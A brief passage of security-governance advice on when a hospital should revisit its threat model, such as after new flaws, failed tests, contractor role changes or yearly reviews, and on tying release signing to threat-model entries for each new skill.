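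The hospital should review the threat model after a newly published flaw, a failed test or an unexplained delivery, even if nobody there has changed anything. It should also review it when a contractor changes jobs but can still edit the ward rules. Staff may forget to report small changes, so the hospital should repeat the whole analysis once a year. New skills can be checked automatically if the release software is set to sign a release only once the threat model has an entry for each new skill.
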